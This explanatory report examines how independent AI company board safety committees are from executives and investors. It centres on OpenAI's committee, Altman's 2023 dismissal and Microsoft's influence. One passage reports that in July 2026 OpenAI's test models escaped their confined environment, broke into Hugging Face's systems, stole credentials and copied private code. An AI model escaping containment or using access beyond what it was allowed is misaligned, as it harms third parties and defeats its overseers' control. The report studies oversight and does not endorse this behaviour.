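# Independence of AI company board safety committees from executives and investors

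## What is a board safety committee, and what does it mean for one to be independent?

A board safety committee is a group of directors that the full board assigns to oversee the safety and security of the company's AI systems. OpenAI set one up in May 2024. Anthropic has a body above the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares and can elect a majority of the directors. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts the risk practices of older industries to AI developers, treats the trust as serving a similar function to a board safety committee. Such bodies may have to hold back a product that the rest of the company wants to sell. People disagree about whether the chief executive, a large investor or a director who owns shares should sit on them or have a say in their decisions.

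### What a board does and why it uses committees

A company's directors act together as its board. The Delaware Code, in *§ 141. Board of directors*, puts a company's business and affairs under the management or direction of its board. Delaware law governs OpenAI's operating company and many other companies. In a large company, the board mostly directs and leaves the managing to executives, the employees who run the company under the chief executive. In *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, a US appeals court case about what makes someone a director, Hardiman (2019) listed six tasks of a board. Three concern the executives, since the board selects the senior officers, controls their pay and delegates administration to them. The board also makes high-level policy, decides on financing and supervises the enterprise as a whole.

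Executives often sit on the board too, where they help to supervise their own work. They are called executive directors. An independent director is not employed by the company and has no tie to it that a given rule treats as compromising, though the rules differ a good deal on which ties count. Both kinds of director owe the same fiduciary duty, which the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes as a duty of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Some countries keep executives off the board that supervises them. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), the main international standard on the subject, describes two-tier systems in which a supervisory board of non-executives oversees a management board made up entirely of executives.

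Boards delegate work to committees partly to save time, since a few directors can examine the accounts or the company's risks more closely than a full board with a long agenda. Committees also help with conflicts of interest. Executives should not set their own pay, and the people who prepare the accounts should not also vouch for them. The OECD therefore advises boards to consider giving such matters to committees that have a minimum number of independent directors or consist entirely of them.

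Both reasons apply to AI. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Developments for Directors*, nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have delegated oversight of AI to a committee, often the audit or governance committee. Most of those companies use AI built by others. A safety committee at a company that develops the most capable models has a narrower remit but more responsibility, since it may have to decide whether a model is safe enough for the public to use.

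### Advising and stopping

Board committees' powers vary widely. They usually monitor and advise, and the OECD holds that the whole board stays responsible for decisions unless the law provides otherwise. But the Delaware Code lets a board give a committee all of its own powers over the company's business, with a few exceptions, such as changing the bylaws. Whether a safety committee can stop a release therefore depends on the wording of the document that created it.

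In May 2024, OpenAI announced a safety committee that included its chief executive and could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). In September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024), and Fortune (2024) reported that it would now be able to delay launches. OpenAI (2025) later described this power as "authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved".

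A board can ignore an advisory committee's report and let a launch go ahead. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ability to warn, audit or recommend is not control, and that a power to stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. By that standard, OpenAI's committee has some evidence of its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Kolter added that on many other occasions the committee's requests for more data had held a model up. The line between advising and stopping is therefore less clear in practice than on paper, because a question that the company has to answer before launch already causes a small delay.

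At many AI developers, outsiders cannot tell who holds power. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

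### Four routes of influence

An executive or an investor can influence a safety committee in four ways, and only one of them requires a seat.

The most obvious way for an executive or investor to influence a safety committee is to sit on it. Members vote, argue, help set the agenda and hear the others' concerns. For example, a chief executive who sits on a committee of four might vote against delaying a model that she has already promised to customers for June.

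People who attend committee meetings without being members can speak but not vote. Some are guests, such as an executive who is invited to present test results and stays for the discussion. Others are board observers, who have a standing right to attend. Wolf (2019), in *Rights and Obligations of Board Observers*, explains that observers typically attend meetings, receive the board's papers and join in the discussion, and that investors often negotiate for this right instead of a board seat. Most practitioners think observers do not owe a director's fiduciary duties, so their obligations, including confidentiality, come almost entirely from contract. An observer from a strategic investor (an investor that is also a supplier, customer or competitor of the company) could, for example, tell the committee that a two-month delay would wreck the launch of the investor's own product.

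People disagree about how much influence nonvoting board observers have. In the case that Hardiman decided, a company selling shares to the public had told buyers that its two observers could not vote but might "significantly influence the outcome" of matters before the board. The court held that this did not make the observers' functions similar to those of directors, because they lacked directors' formal powers. Wolf reports that one judge dissented because the admitted influence implied a role much closer to a director's. The majority was interpreting a statute on liability for misleading investors, so its ruling settles little about whether an observer can influence a safety decision.

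Observer seats can also give a safety committee information about the company it oversees. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the operating company's directors. The committee's chair attends the operating company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Those who choose, pay or remove a committee's members can influence it without attending its meetings. Under the Delaware Code, the holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove a director with or without cause, the board normally sets directors' pay, and a company's charter may give one class of shareholders the right to elect its own directors. A committee member might vote for a delay and learn two months later that the largest shareholder will not support her re-election. Even without a threat, she and her colleagues can infer the connection, and they may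 consider it before the next vote. For outside supervisors placed inside AI companies, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension, and the same questions apply to committee members.

The last route is control of the information and staff the committee relies on. For example, the company's safety team might write a forty-page evaluation with two alarming results, and the chief executive's office might send the committee a two-page summary that omits both. The members could then vote unanimously, in good faith and with no executive in the room, for a release they would have stopped had they read the original. Part-time directors cannot run the tests themselves, so company law has to accept much of this dependence. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers and employees.

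The OECD suggests a partial remedy, which is to give non-executive directors direct access to people such as the head of risk, and outside advice at the company's expense. Another is internal audit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* describes internal auditors who work inside the company but report to the board's audit committee, so the managers they examine don't control their findings. NASA goes further with software that astronauts' lives depend on, which Rosenbacke and colleagues say is checked by a separate team with its own managers and budget. OpenAI's committee appears to fall some way short of that. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though such staff may exist.

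A rule that bars executives and investors from membership is easy to write and check, but it prevents only one form of influence over the committee. Influence through the information the committee receives is probably the hardest to prevent, because the people who know most about a model are the ones who built it.

### Independent of whom?

People often call a director "independent" without specifying what the director is independent of, which makes the term ambiguous. For a safety committee, it could mean independence from management, from investors, or from any financial interest in the outcome.

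Independence from management means that the director does not work for the company and has no close personal or business ties to the people who run it. This is usually the primary meaning of independence in governance codes. Independence from investors means that the director does not represent a large shareholder or have close business ties to one. The OECD notes that laws or governance codes in most jurisdictions call for some directors of this kind, largely to protect small shareholders from large ones. Independence from any financial interest in the outcome is stricter, because it requires that the director's wealth not depend on whether or when the company releases a model.

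Ruth Hall, a hypothetical director, is a retired computer science professor. She has never worked for the company and barely knows its executives, and no investor was involved in her appointment. She took her director's fees in shares, which are now worth more than her house. Hall is independent of management and investors, but she would still lose a lot of money if a delay lowered the share price. If she sold the shares and then took a well-paid job at the company's largest investor, she would lose her independence from investors and might still have a financial interest in the company, in a different form.

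Ordinary corporate governance does not treat Hall's shares as much of a problem, and may even welcome them. Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that many companies want their outside directors to build up shares because this aligns them with the shareholders, according to updated British guidance, though boards must take care to preserve independence. In its rules on conflict-of-interest deals, the Delaware Code does not count a benefit that goes to stockholders generally as a "material interest". That makes sense if the worry is a director who enriches himself at the stockholders' expense, but it helps much less when the stockholders as a group would gain from a release and somebody else would bear the risk.

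### The conflict, and the case for insiders

Delaying a launch quickly costs the company money, because customers wait or go to a rival and expensive computers earn less than planned. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a company that pauses while its competitors carry on could also lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. An executive may sincerely find that argument persuasive, but one whose bonus depends on the launch also has a financial reason to accept it.

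Much of the harm from a dangerous model, on the other hand, would fall on people who neither own the company nor work for it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their confined environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, the models stole internal credentials and copied private code. The incident also damaged OpenAI's reputation and its own systems. A developer always has some selfish reason to be careful because it bears part of the harm from an accident, but that reason doesn't extend to the harm that falls on others. Economists call this harm to others an externality, and it is likely to be larger for more severe accidents.

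Independence is not enough, because a director with no shares and no friends in management still owes a duty to the company and its stockholders, and may sincerely conclude that this duty favours a launch. Somebody also has to tell the director whose interests count. Not For Private Gain explains that, under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors making safety and security decisions may consider only the company's mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, and not the stockholders' financial interests. Independence makes it easier to believe that a director is following such an instruction.

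The main argument against independence is that outsiders know less and may make worse decisions. Surveys give this some support. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* cites one in which two-thirds of directors said their boards did not know enough about AI, and another in which only 23 per cent described themselves as fluent in it. These surveys covered directors of companies in general, and directors of AI developers presumably know more. Even so, a committee that cannot follow a technical evaluation may hold back a harmless model because of one alarming chart, or approve a dangerous one because the presenters sounded confident. A chief executive who talks to the engineers every day is less likely to make these mistakes.

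Some people, though perhaps not many, have both the technical knowledge and enough distance from the company. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed the researcher Paul Christiano to its safety committee. He founded a nonprofit devoted to aligning AI with human interests and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He also led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. The field is young and a few companies have employed a large share of its experts, so a rule against any past tie would exclude many of the people best able to assess the evidence.

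A committee can learn what an executive knows without giving the executive a vote. It can question the chief executive for as long as it likes, then decide in a closed session with only its members present. Defenders of executive membership have to show that something valuable is lost when the chief executive leaves before the vote.

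## Should the chief executive sit on the safety committee?

OpenAI has had a safety committee both with and without its chief executive. Sam Altman was a member when the board formed the committee in May 2024, and he left it less than four months later.

### The committee of May 2024

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 and named four directors to lead it. They were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Bret Taylor, who chaired both the board and the committee; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five senior employees were also members: the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; the head of security, Matt Knight; and the heads of preparedness (Aleksander Madry), safety systems (Lilian Weng) and alignment science (John Schulman). Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined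 in June when he became a director.

Six of the nine original members worked for OpenAI, and five of those six worked under Altman. OpenAI did not say whether the five could vote. The other three members, Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman, were not employees, so outsiders were a majority of the directors on the committee but a minority of its members. Press accounts disagreed about who led the committee and whether it included outsiders. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, wrote that Altman would lead it. SiliconANGLE (2024) described an all-insider panel, while Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024) called Taylor an "outside chairman".

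The committee had 90 days to evaluate and develop OpenAI's safety processes before making recommendations to the full board. It could not hold back a model, although OpenAI had just begun training its next frontier model. Altman sat on both the committee and the full board, so he would help write the recommendations and then help decide whether to adopt them.

The timing of the committee's announcement made people suspicious. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike had left the company earlier that month. They had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping AI systems under human control if they became smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team less than ten days before it announced the committee, according to Morris. When he left, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed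 with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time. A committee that included the company's top leader was therefore unlikely to reassure anyone who agreed with him.

### Who objected, and to what

IT Brew criticized the membership of OpenAI's safety committee in its 2024 headline, *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*, and SiliconANGLE reported that observers worried such a panel might provide little or no independent oversight.

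Five US senators sent Altman twelve questions in July 2024, but they did not object to his membership of the safety committee. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), asked whether OpenAI planned to involve independent experts in its governance, "such as in its safety and security committee". Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI’s Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024) reported that Altman's seat had drawn criticism from US senators, but the letter is milder than that.

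Former employees were harsher, though mostly about the company as a whole. In August several of them wrote to California's leaders about a state bill on AI safety. In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), quoted by Tech.co, they said they had resigned from OpenAI because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop its AI systems". The same month, Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that nearly half of the staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. Kokotajlo also said that people focused on safety had lost influence since Altman returned.

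Some objections were to Altman personally. When the board dismissed him in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", as TIME recounts. A revolt by employees and investors soon reversed the decision. Fortune (2025), drawing on an article by the journalist Karen Hao, reported that Sutskever and the former chief technology officer Mira Murati had both told people in 2023 that they did not want Altman to lead OpenAI to artificial general intelligence. Warren and Trahan (2024), a senator and a member of the House of Representatives, also pointed to his outside investments, which press reports valued at $2.8 billion or more. His stake in Reddit had gained $69 million when Reddit announced a deal with OpenAI. He had also invested in Rain AI, a chip developer, and OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. Warren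 and Trahan argued that such interests might strengthen his incentive to release products quickly. That is possible, but a two-month delay to one model seems unlikely to have cost him much through either investment.

Other objections would apply to any chief executive. BOOM's *OpenAI Shifts To Independent Oversight, Altman Steps Down From Safety Committee* reported doubts that members could judge the models objectively while Altman had a leading role. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had both left the board after Altman's reinstatement, went further in The Economist in May 2024, writing that without external oversight, self-regulation of this kind "will end up unenforceable", even with the best of intentions. On their view, changing the committee's membership could not be enough.

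Appointing a different chief executive would have resolved the personal objections, but every general objection to a chief executive sitting on the committee would have remained. The complaint about candour is also a weak argument against the seat in particular, because a chief executive can withhold information from directors at least as easily from outside the committee. Its members would still depend on the company for their facts.

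### The change of September 2024

On 16 September 2024 OpenAI published the committee's recommendations, the first of which was to establish "independent governance for safety & security". Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined the board in August, became the committee's chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on, but Altman, Taylor and the employees left, so nobody on the committee now worked for OpenAI.

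OpenAI hardly explained the decision. It presented independence as the committee's own idea and did not mention Altman. Morris (2024) inferred in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that the company wanted to settle concerns about conflicts of interest, which is plausible. Altman was a member during the review, so he presumably helped recommend his own departure. Taylor's exit is harder to explain, since he was not an employee and a ban on executives would have let him stay.

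The committee also gained the power to delay a release, though the wording leaves some doubt about whether it holds that power alone. It was to oversee launches "along with the full board", where Altman still had a vote. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter described the power modestly, as an ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The difference may not have mattered in practice so far. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter later testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

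Critics still found the committee lacking. Tech.co pointed out that its "independent" members already sat on OpenAI's board. A writer for Lawfare argued that independent oversight committees have proved ineffective when they work alone, and proposed protecting the overseers from removal and changing their incentives, much as American law does for independent agencies. The day after the announcement, Toner and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, testified before a Senate subcommittee. *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2024) provides a transcript. The Decoder reported that Toner described cases in which companies had ignored safety concerns to release products sooner. According to TechTarget, Saunders doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time and said the incentive to deploy fast applied "to the entire industry". If he is right, replacing one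 executive with four outsiders does not reduce that pressure on the company.

Altman had lost his vote on the committee, but he still ran the company that reported safety test results to it. OpenAI said that "company leadership" would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee would have regular contact with the safety and security teams. That contact could correct a slanted briefing if the teams' staff feel able to contradict their bosses.

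### What a chief executive would add

People usually want the chief executive on the committee for their knowledge. An outside expert can often answer technical questions, but the chief executive's knowledge of the company is harder to replace. They may know which team is too stretched to fix a fault by Friday, what the sales staff have promised, or whether engineers could release the model to a few hundred users first. Outside directors may not think to ask about such things, and may choose a clumsy remedy as a result.

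But members can get this knowledge by asking for it, and outsiders are free to write some things that a chief executive could hardly write in the month of a launch. When Christiano joined OpenAI's committee in September 2026, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

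A better argument for including the chief executive is speed. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, staff had several chances to stop the tests. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June they linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it was not required. On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server, and on 7 July the company resumed its cyber evaluations. A chief executive could have stopped the tests with one message, whereas part-time directors could hardly have met, read the evidence and decided in those three days.

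A chief executive can slow a model down without a seat on the safety committee. OpenAI's executives did so in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development of Astra, a forthcoming model, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's own safety framework required the slowdown. The committee's consent matters most when executives want to go ahead, and a wait of a few days is usually tolerable then. The need for speed is therefore a reason to let the chief executive stop work at once, but a weak reason to give him a vote on resuming it.

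The last argument for including the chief executive is that he may carry out a delay more willingly if he has argued the matter through than if he receives an order. A delay requires moving engineers onto the problem, finding computing time for more tests and explaining the change to customers. A chief executive left off the committee may also come to treat safety as the committee's job and see his own as getting past it. The failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 shows that directors cannot always enforce a decision against a popular chief executive. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against this argument, since the company apparently complied with the committee's requests for delay even though Altman was not a member. But Kolter had an interest in describing his committee as effective, and it had made only two formal requests, neither of which may have hurt the company much.

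### What the seat would cost

By the time a model reaches the committee, the chief executive has usually approved the launch plan, set the date and told investors about it. A chief executive who then votes on whether the launch is safe enough is judging their own work. If the test results are ambiguous, even an honest chief executive will tend to read them in the way that lets the launch go ahead as planned, as most people would.

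The chief executive's presence also affects what others are willing to say. On the committee of May 2024, a head of safety testing who wanted another month of testing would have had to ask for it in front of the chief executive, who could cut her budget. OpenAI's employees also had financial reasons for caution. TIME reports that the company had asked departing staff to sign agreements that could strip them of shares they had already earned if they criticised it, though OpenAI said it had never enforced these terms and would remove them. Outside directors have less to lose, but they work with the chief executive at every board meeting, and on a small committee he can see who opposed him.

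Removing the chief executive from the safety committee does not ensure that staff will feel free to speak. In October 2026, two years after Altman left OpenAI's committee, three safety employees whom the company had just dismissed, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to its members. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press and maintained that their contacts with outside organisations were part of their jobs. This is their side of a dispute, and people who have just lost their jobs may overestimate how frightened others are. But if they are even partly right, staff can be afraid of executives who do not sit on the committee.

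The risk that a chief executive will control the agenda is a weaker reason to keep him off the committee than it first appears. Taylor chaired OpenAI's first committee, so Altman's membership did not give him formal control of what it discussed. A chief executive can shape the discussion more effectively without attending, for example by having his staff send the committee 300 pages on Tuesday evening for a launch on Thursday.

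### Attending without a vote

A compromise is for the chief executive to attend part of the meeting, answer questions and leave before the members decide. Whether this works depends largely on the order of events.

The members should hear the safety staff first, with no executives in the room, so that they know what to ask. Then the chief executive comes in, explains the plan and responds to the concerns without learning who raised them. After he leaves, the members can bring the safety staff back to check what he said, because otherwise his version is the last one they hear. The members then deliberate in closed session, and the chair can phone him if they have a new question. Once they have decided, the chair should give him the reasons the same day, since he cannot carry out the decision well if he has to guess what worried them.

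Closed sessions work better as a routine. If members ask the chief executive to leave only when they distrust him, the request becomes an accusation, and polite directors will put it off until they are very worried. If he leaves every meeting at the same point, nobody has to explain why. Private conversations with safety staff should be routine for the same reason.

Even if the chief executive leaves before the committee decides, he will probably work out who objected at a company with only three people on its safety testing team. He may also still vote on the decision if he sits on the full board and it can overrule the committee. OpenAI did not say in September 2024 whether executives would leave before the committee decided, or what would happen if the committee and the full board disagreed.

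Even so, the middle course keeps nearly everything that makes a chief executive useful to the committee. He can't hear the members deliberate or answer their doubts as they arise, but a phone call and a prompt explanation make up for most of that, so there is little reason to give him a vote.

### One release under the three arrangements

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, two weeks before it formed the committee. Warren and Trahan cited an employee's warning that the company had compressed the model's safety timetable. According to CapEdge, OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognised that the launch was stressful for its teams.

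Suppose the committee had already existed and had the power to delay, and that only directors could vote. Suppose also (these details are invented) that the testers had found nothing alarming but had finished only half their planned tests. They wanted two more weeks, but the company had already announced the date.

If Altman is a voting member, he speaks early and well. He says that half of the tests are clean and that the team can run the rest after launch. He also offers to start with a small group of users, a sensible idea no one else had thought of. The head of preparedness, who had meant to insist on the two weeks, says she could "probably live with" this. Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman can still outvote Altman three to one. But if he persuades one of them, the vote is tied, and the launch probably goes ahead because a delay has no majority.

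If the committee excludes Altman entirely, the head of preparedness says plainly that she wants the two-week delay. Nobody mentions a limited release, so the directors think they must choose between launching to everyone and launching to no one, and they vote for the delay. Altman hears about it that evening and has to cancel the event. The decision is safe but perhaps more expensive than necessary, and his staff may share less information with the committee next time.

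Under the middle course, the head of preparedness makes her case before Altman arrives. He then proposes the limited release and leaves. The members call her back and ask whether a limited release would deal with her concern. She says it would for most of the missing tests, but not for those on the model's new voice feature. The members approve a limited release without voice and hold back the rest for two weeks. This is probably the best of the three results, but it depends on her being willing to say the same thing after Altman's visit as before it.

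In all three versions, the directors decide after the date has been announced, knowing how a cancellation would look in the press. If they had seen the test plan before OpenAI chose the date, the extra two weeks would have done the company very little harm.

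## How can an investor influence safety oversight without a vote?

In November 2023, Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no observer at its meetings. But it was OpenAI's largest investor, ran the computers OpenAI used, and held a licence to OpenAI's technology. When the board dismissed Sam Altman that month, Microsoft helped get him reinstated within five days.

### How the dismissal came undone

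OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members. Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, worked for OpenAI, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo did not. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever testified about the dismissal in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), the directors relied partly on a report by Sutskever that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that did not favour the development of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI). Safety was therefore one of the concerns, although the board's public statement was about candour.

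Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later investigated whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) records that Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before it became public. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), published that day, Nadella promised to keep working with OpenAI's interim leader, Mira Murati, and said Microsoft's long-term agreement gave it "full access to everything we need".

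By Saturday evening Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had papers ready for a new subsidiary that could support Altman, according to court filings examined by GeekWire, a technology news site. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a research team at Microsoft. On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a petition threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Early on Tuesday Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, confirmed that any of them could have a job there. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner and McCauley would leave the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers would join it.

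Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign much easier to carry out. Many of them had unvested shares that might be worth little if the company fell apart. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. Employees may not have known that figure, but they had a financial reason to want Altman back and somewhere to go if the directors refused. They could probably have continued much of the same work at Microsoft, which had the licence and the computers. Loyalty mattered too. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

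Sutskever voted to bring Altman back. He testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called the reversal "a Hail Mary".

The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. Microsoft had almost no direct contact with the directors, and OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition. But the CMA found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. Microsoft's motives seem to have been mainly commercial, which suggests that an investor can help undo a board's decision without caring much about the board's reasons. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk's company, xAI.

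Altman also asked Microsoft's executives about candidates for the new board. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* describes their text messages, which became evidence at the trial. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. When asked in court why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem and that he wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

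Microsoft had no right to appoint OpenAI's directors, but in this exchange it helped screen the people who would oversee its supplier, and one of its criteria was whether they had links to its rivals. GeekWire called the exchange "something closer to a shadow veto", which is a little too strong, because Summers joined the board even though Smith thought him "too risky". Nadella also pointed out that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored the advice.

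A safety committee that delays a model for two months is unlikely to provoke anything like this, since few employees would resign over a delay. The danger is greater if the decision leads to a confrontation with the chief executive and the directors have to choose between backing down and losing the staff.

### The observer seat

OpenAI offered Microsoft an observer seat at the end of November 2023, and according to the CMA, Microsoft formally gained the right to one in December. Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements had given it the stronger right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never used that right, and the 2023 agreement dropped it.

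Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in a letter dated 9 July 2024. The letter said that Microsoft had seen "significant progress by the newly formed board", was confident in OpenAI's direction and no longer thought its limited role necessary (Chan, 2024, *Microsoft resigns from OpenAI board as antitrust scrutiny intensifies*). It also said that the seat had given Microsoft insight into the board's work "without compromising its independence" (Meyer, 2024, *It’s for the best that Microsoft and Apple won’t be observing OpenAI’s*).

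The European Commission had decided earlier in 2024 that Microsoft had not taken control of OpenAI, but in June it said it would look at the partnership again under other competition rules. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the CMA were also examining it. Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer quoted by Chan, thought it hard not to conclude that this scrutiny had heavily influenced Microsoft's decision, though he was inferring a motive from the timing. Both accounts may be true, since Microsoft had little reason to risk a dispute with three regulators over a seat it no longer needed.

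Apple, which planned to build ChatGPT into its devices, had reportedly been about to get a similar role. Meyer wrote that Apple would not take it up, but Robson (2024), in *Microsoft gives up OpenAI observer seat amid regulator scrutiny*, reported that Apple had been seeking a seat and that OpenAI had decided to have no more observers. It is unclear whether Apple declined or OpenAI withdrew the offer.

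OpenAI replaced the seats with regular meetings for its partners and investors, including Microsoft, Apple and the investment firms Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures. It said the meetings would also strengthen collaboration on safety and security. Microsoft could thus no longer sit in on board meetings, but it could still discuss safety with OpenAI.

### What an observer can do

A board observer's most useful right is often access to the board's papers. Suppose an investor's observer reads in them that a model has failed a security test and will probably miss its June launch. Even if she says nothing at the board meeting, she can tell the investor about the delay weeks before customers learn of it, provided her contract allows this. The investor's chief executive can then call the developer's chief executive and ask whether the test really matters. If the investor also builds models, it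 can bring forward a competing product.

An observer who speaks can have more influence. The directors know that she represents the company that supplies their computers, so her remark that a delay would be "difficult for us" may affect their decision more than a director's vote would. A US district court reasoned similarly about the two observers in *Obasi v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals*, the case about misleading share sales. It said that people with the power to influence a board arguably had more influence than a director with a single vote.

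The appeals court overturned that ruling. Hardiman pointed to two differences between the observers and directors besides the missing vote. The observers were aligned with the investment bank that had chosen them, not with the company, and their terms ended automatically, so shareholders could not vote them out. Hardiman compared them to an outside analyst whose opinion might sway a board but who has no power over it.

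These differences protected the observers from a lawsuit, but they are also good reasons to keep an investor's observer out of a safety discussion. The observer hears what a director hears, but may be loyal to somebody else, and the company's shareholders cannot remove her. The court held that only the company's written description of the observers' role counted under that statute, and it did not examine how they behaved in practice. It noted that insider trading rules are different because they depend on access to information.

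Since an observer's duties come mostly from her contract and the law is uncertain, Wolf advises companies to settle them at the start. For a safety committee, the important terms are whether she may attend committee meetings as well as full board meetings, whether the chair can withhold papers or ask her to leave, and whom she may tell afterwards. If her confidentiality agreement lets her report to "affiliates and advisers", news of a delay could reach the people most likely to oppose it.

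### Observers and competition law

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American competition statute, also bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies at the same time. The ban applies without proof of harm because it is meant to remove the temptation to coordinate or swap secrets.

Musk alleged that Microsoft and OpenAI had broken this rule twice. Reid Hoffman had been a director of both companies until March 2023, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice president, had been the observer. The defendants replied that the matter was moot because both people had left. In January 2025, the antitrust agencies argued in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) that an observer may count as a director "in certain circumstances". Otherwise, they reasoned, a company could place an agent on a rival's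 board by changing the agent's title. They also argued that a resignation does not by itself end a claim, because the company might do the same thing again or might still hold sensitive information obtained through the seat.

The agencies took no position on whether Microsoft and OpenAI had broken the law. The companies may have been exempt, because Section 8 does not apply if either company's competing sales are less than 2 per cent of its total sales. The CMA gives Microsoft's revenue for the 2024 financial year as about $245 billion, so 2 per cent would be about $4.9 billion. Microsoft's sales in competition with OpenAI may have been smaller than that, depending on which products count.

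The agencies will probably keep their position on observers. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson, joined by fellow Republican commissioner Melissa Holyoak, welcomed the filing but would have left out a separate argument based on the FTC's own statute. The law firm Cadwalader, in *FTC DOJ board observers are subject to the antitrust laws prohibition on*, therefore considered the position on observers unanimous and thought the incoming majority was unlikely to change it. Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny’s Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025) likewise told companies to expect closer scrutiny of shared directors.

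Competition law protects a safety committee from investor influence only incidentally. It may keep out an observer from a rival developer, but not one from a pension fund or a chip maker that sells no models, even if a delayed release would cost that investor billions.

### Influence that needs no seat

The CMA's investigation gives the most detailed public account of how an investor can influence an AI developer from outside the boardroom. British law distinguishes "material influence", the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, from "de facto control", the ability to determine it. The CMA found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and that the influence was strong, but that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither, but later described how Microsoft could put pressure on it through five critical inputs.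 The published decision does not name these inputs.

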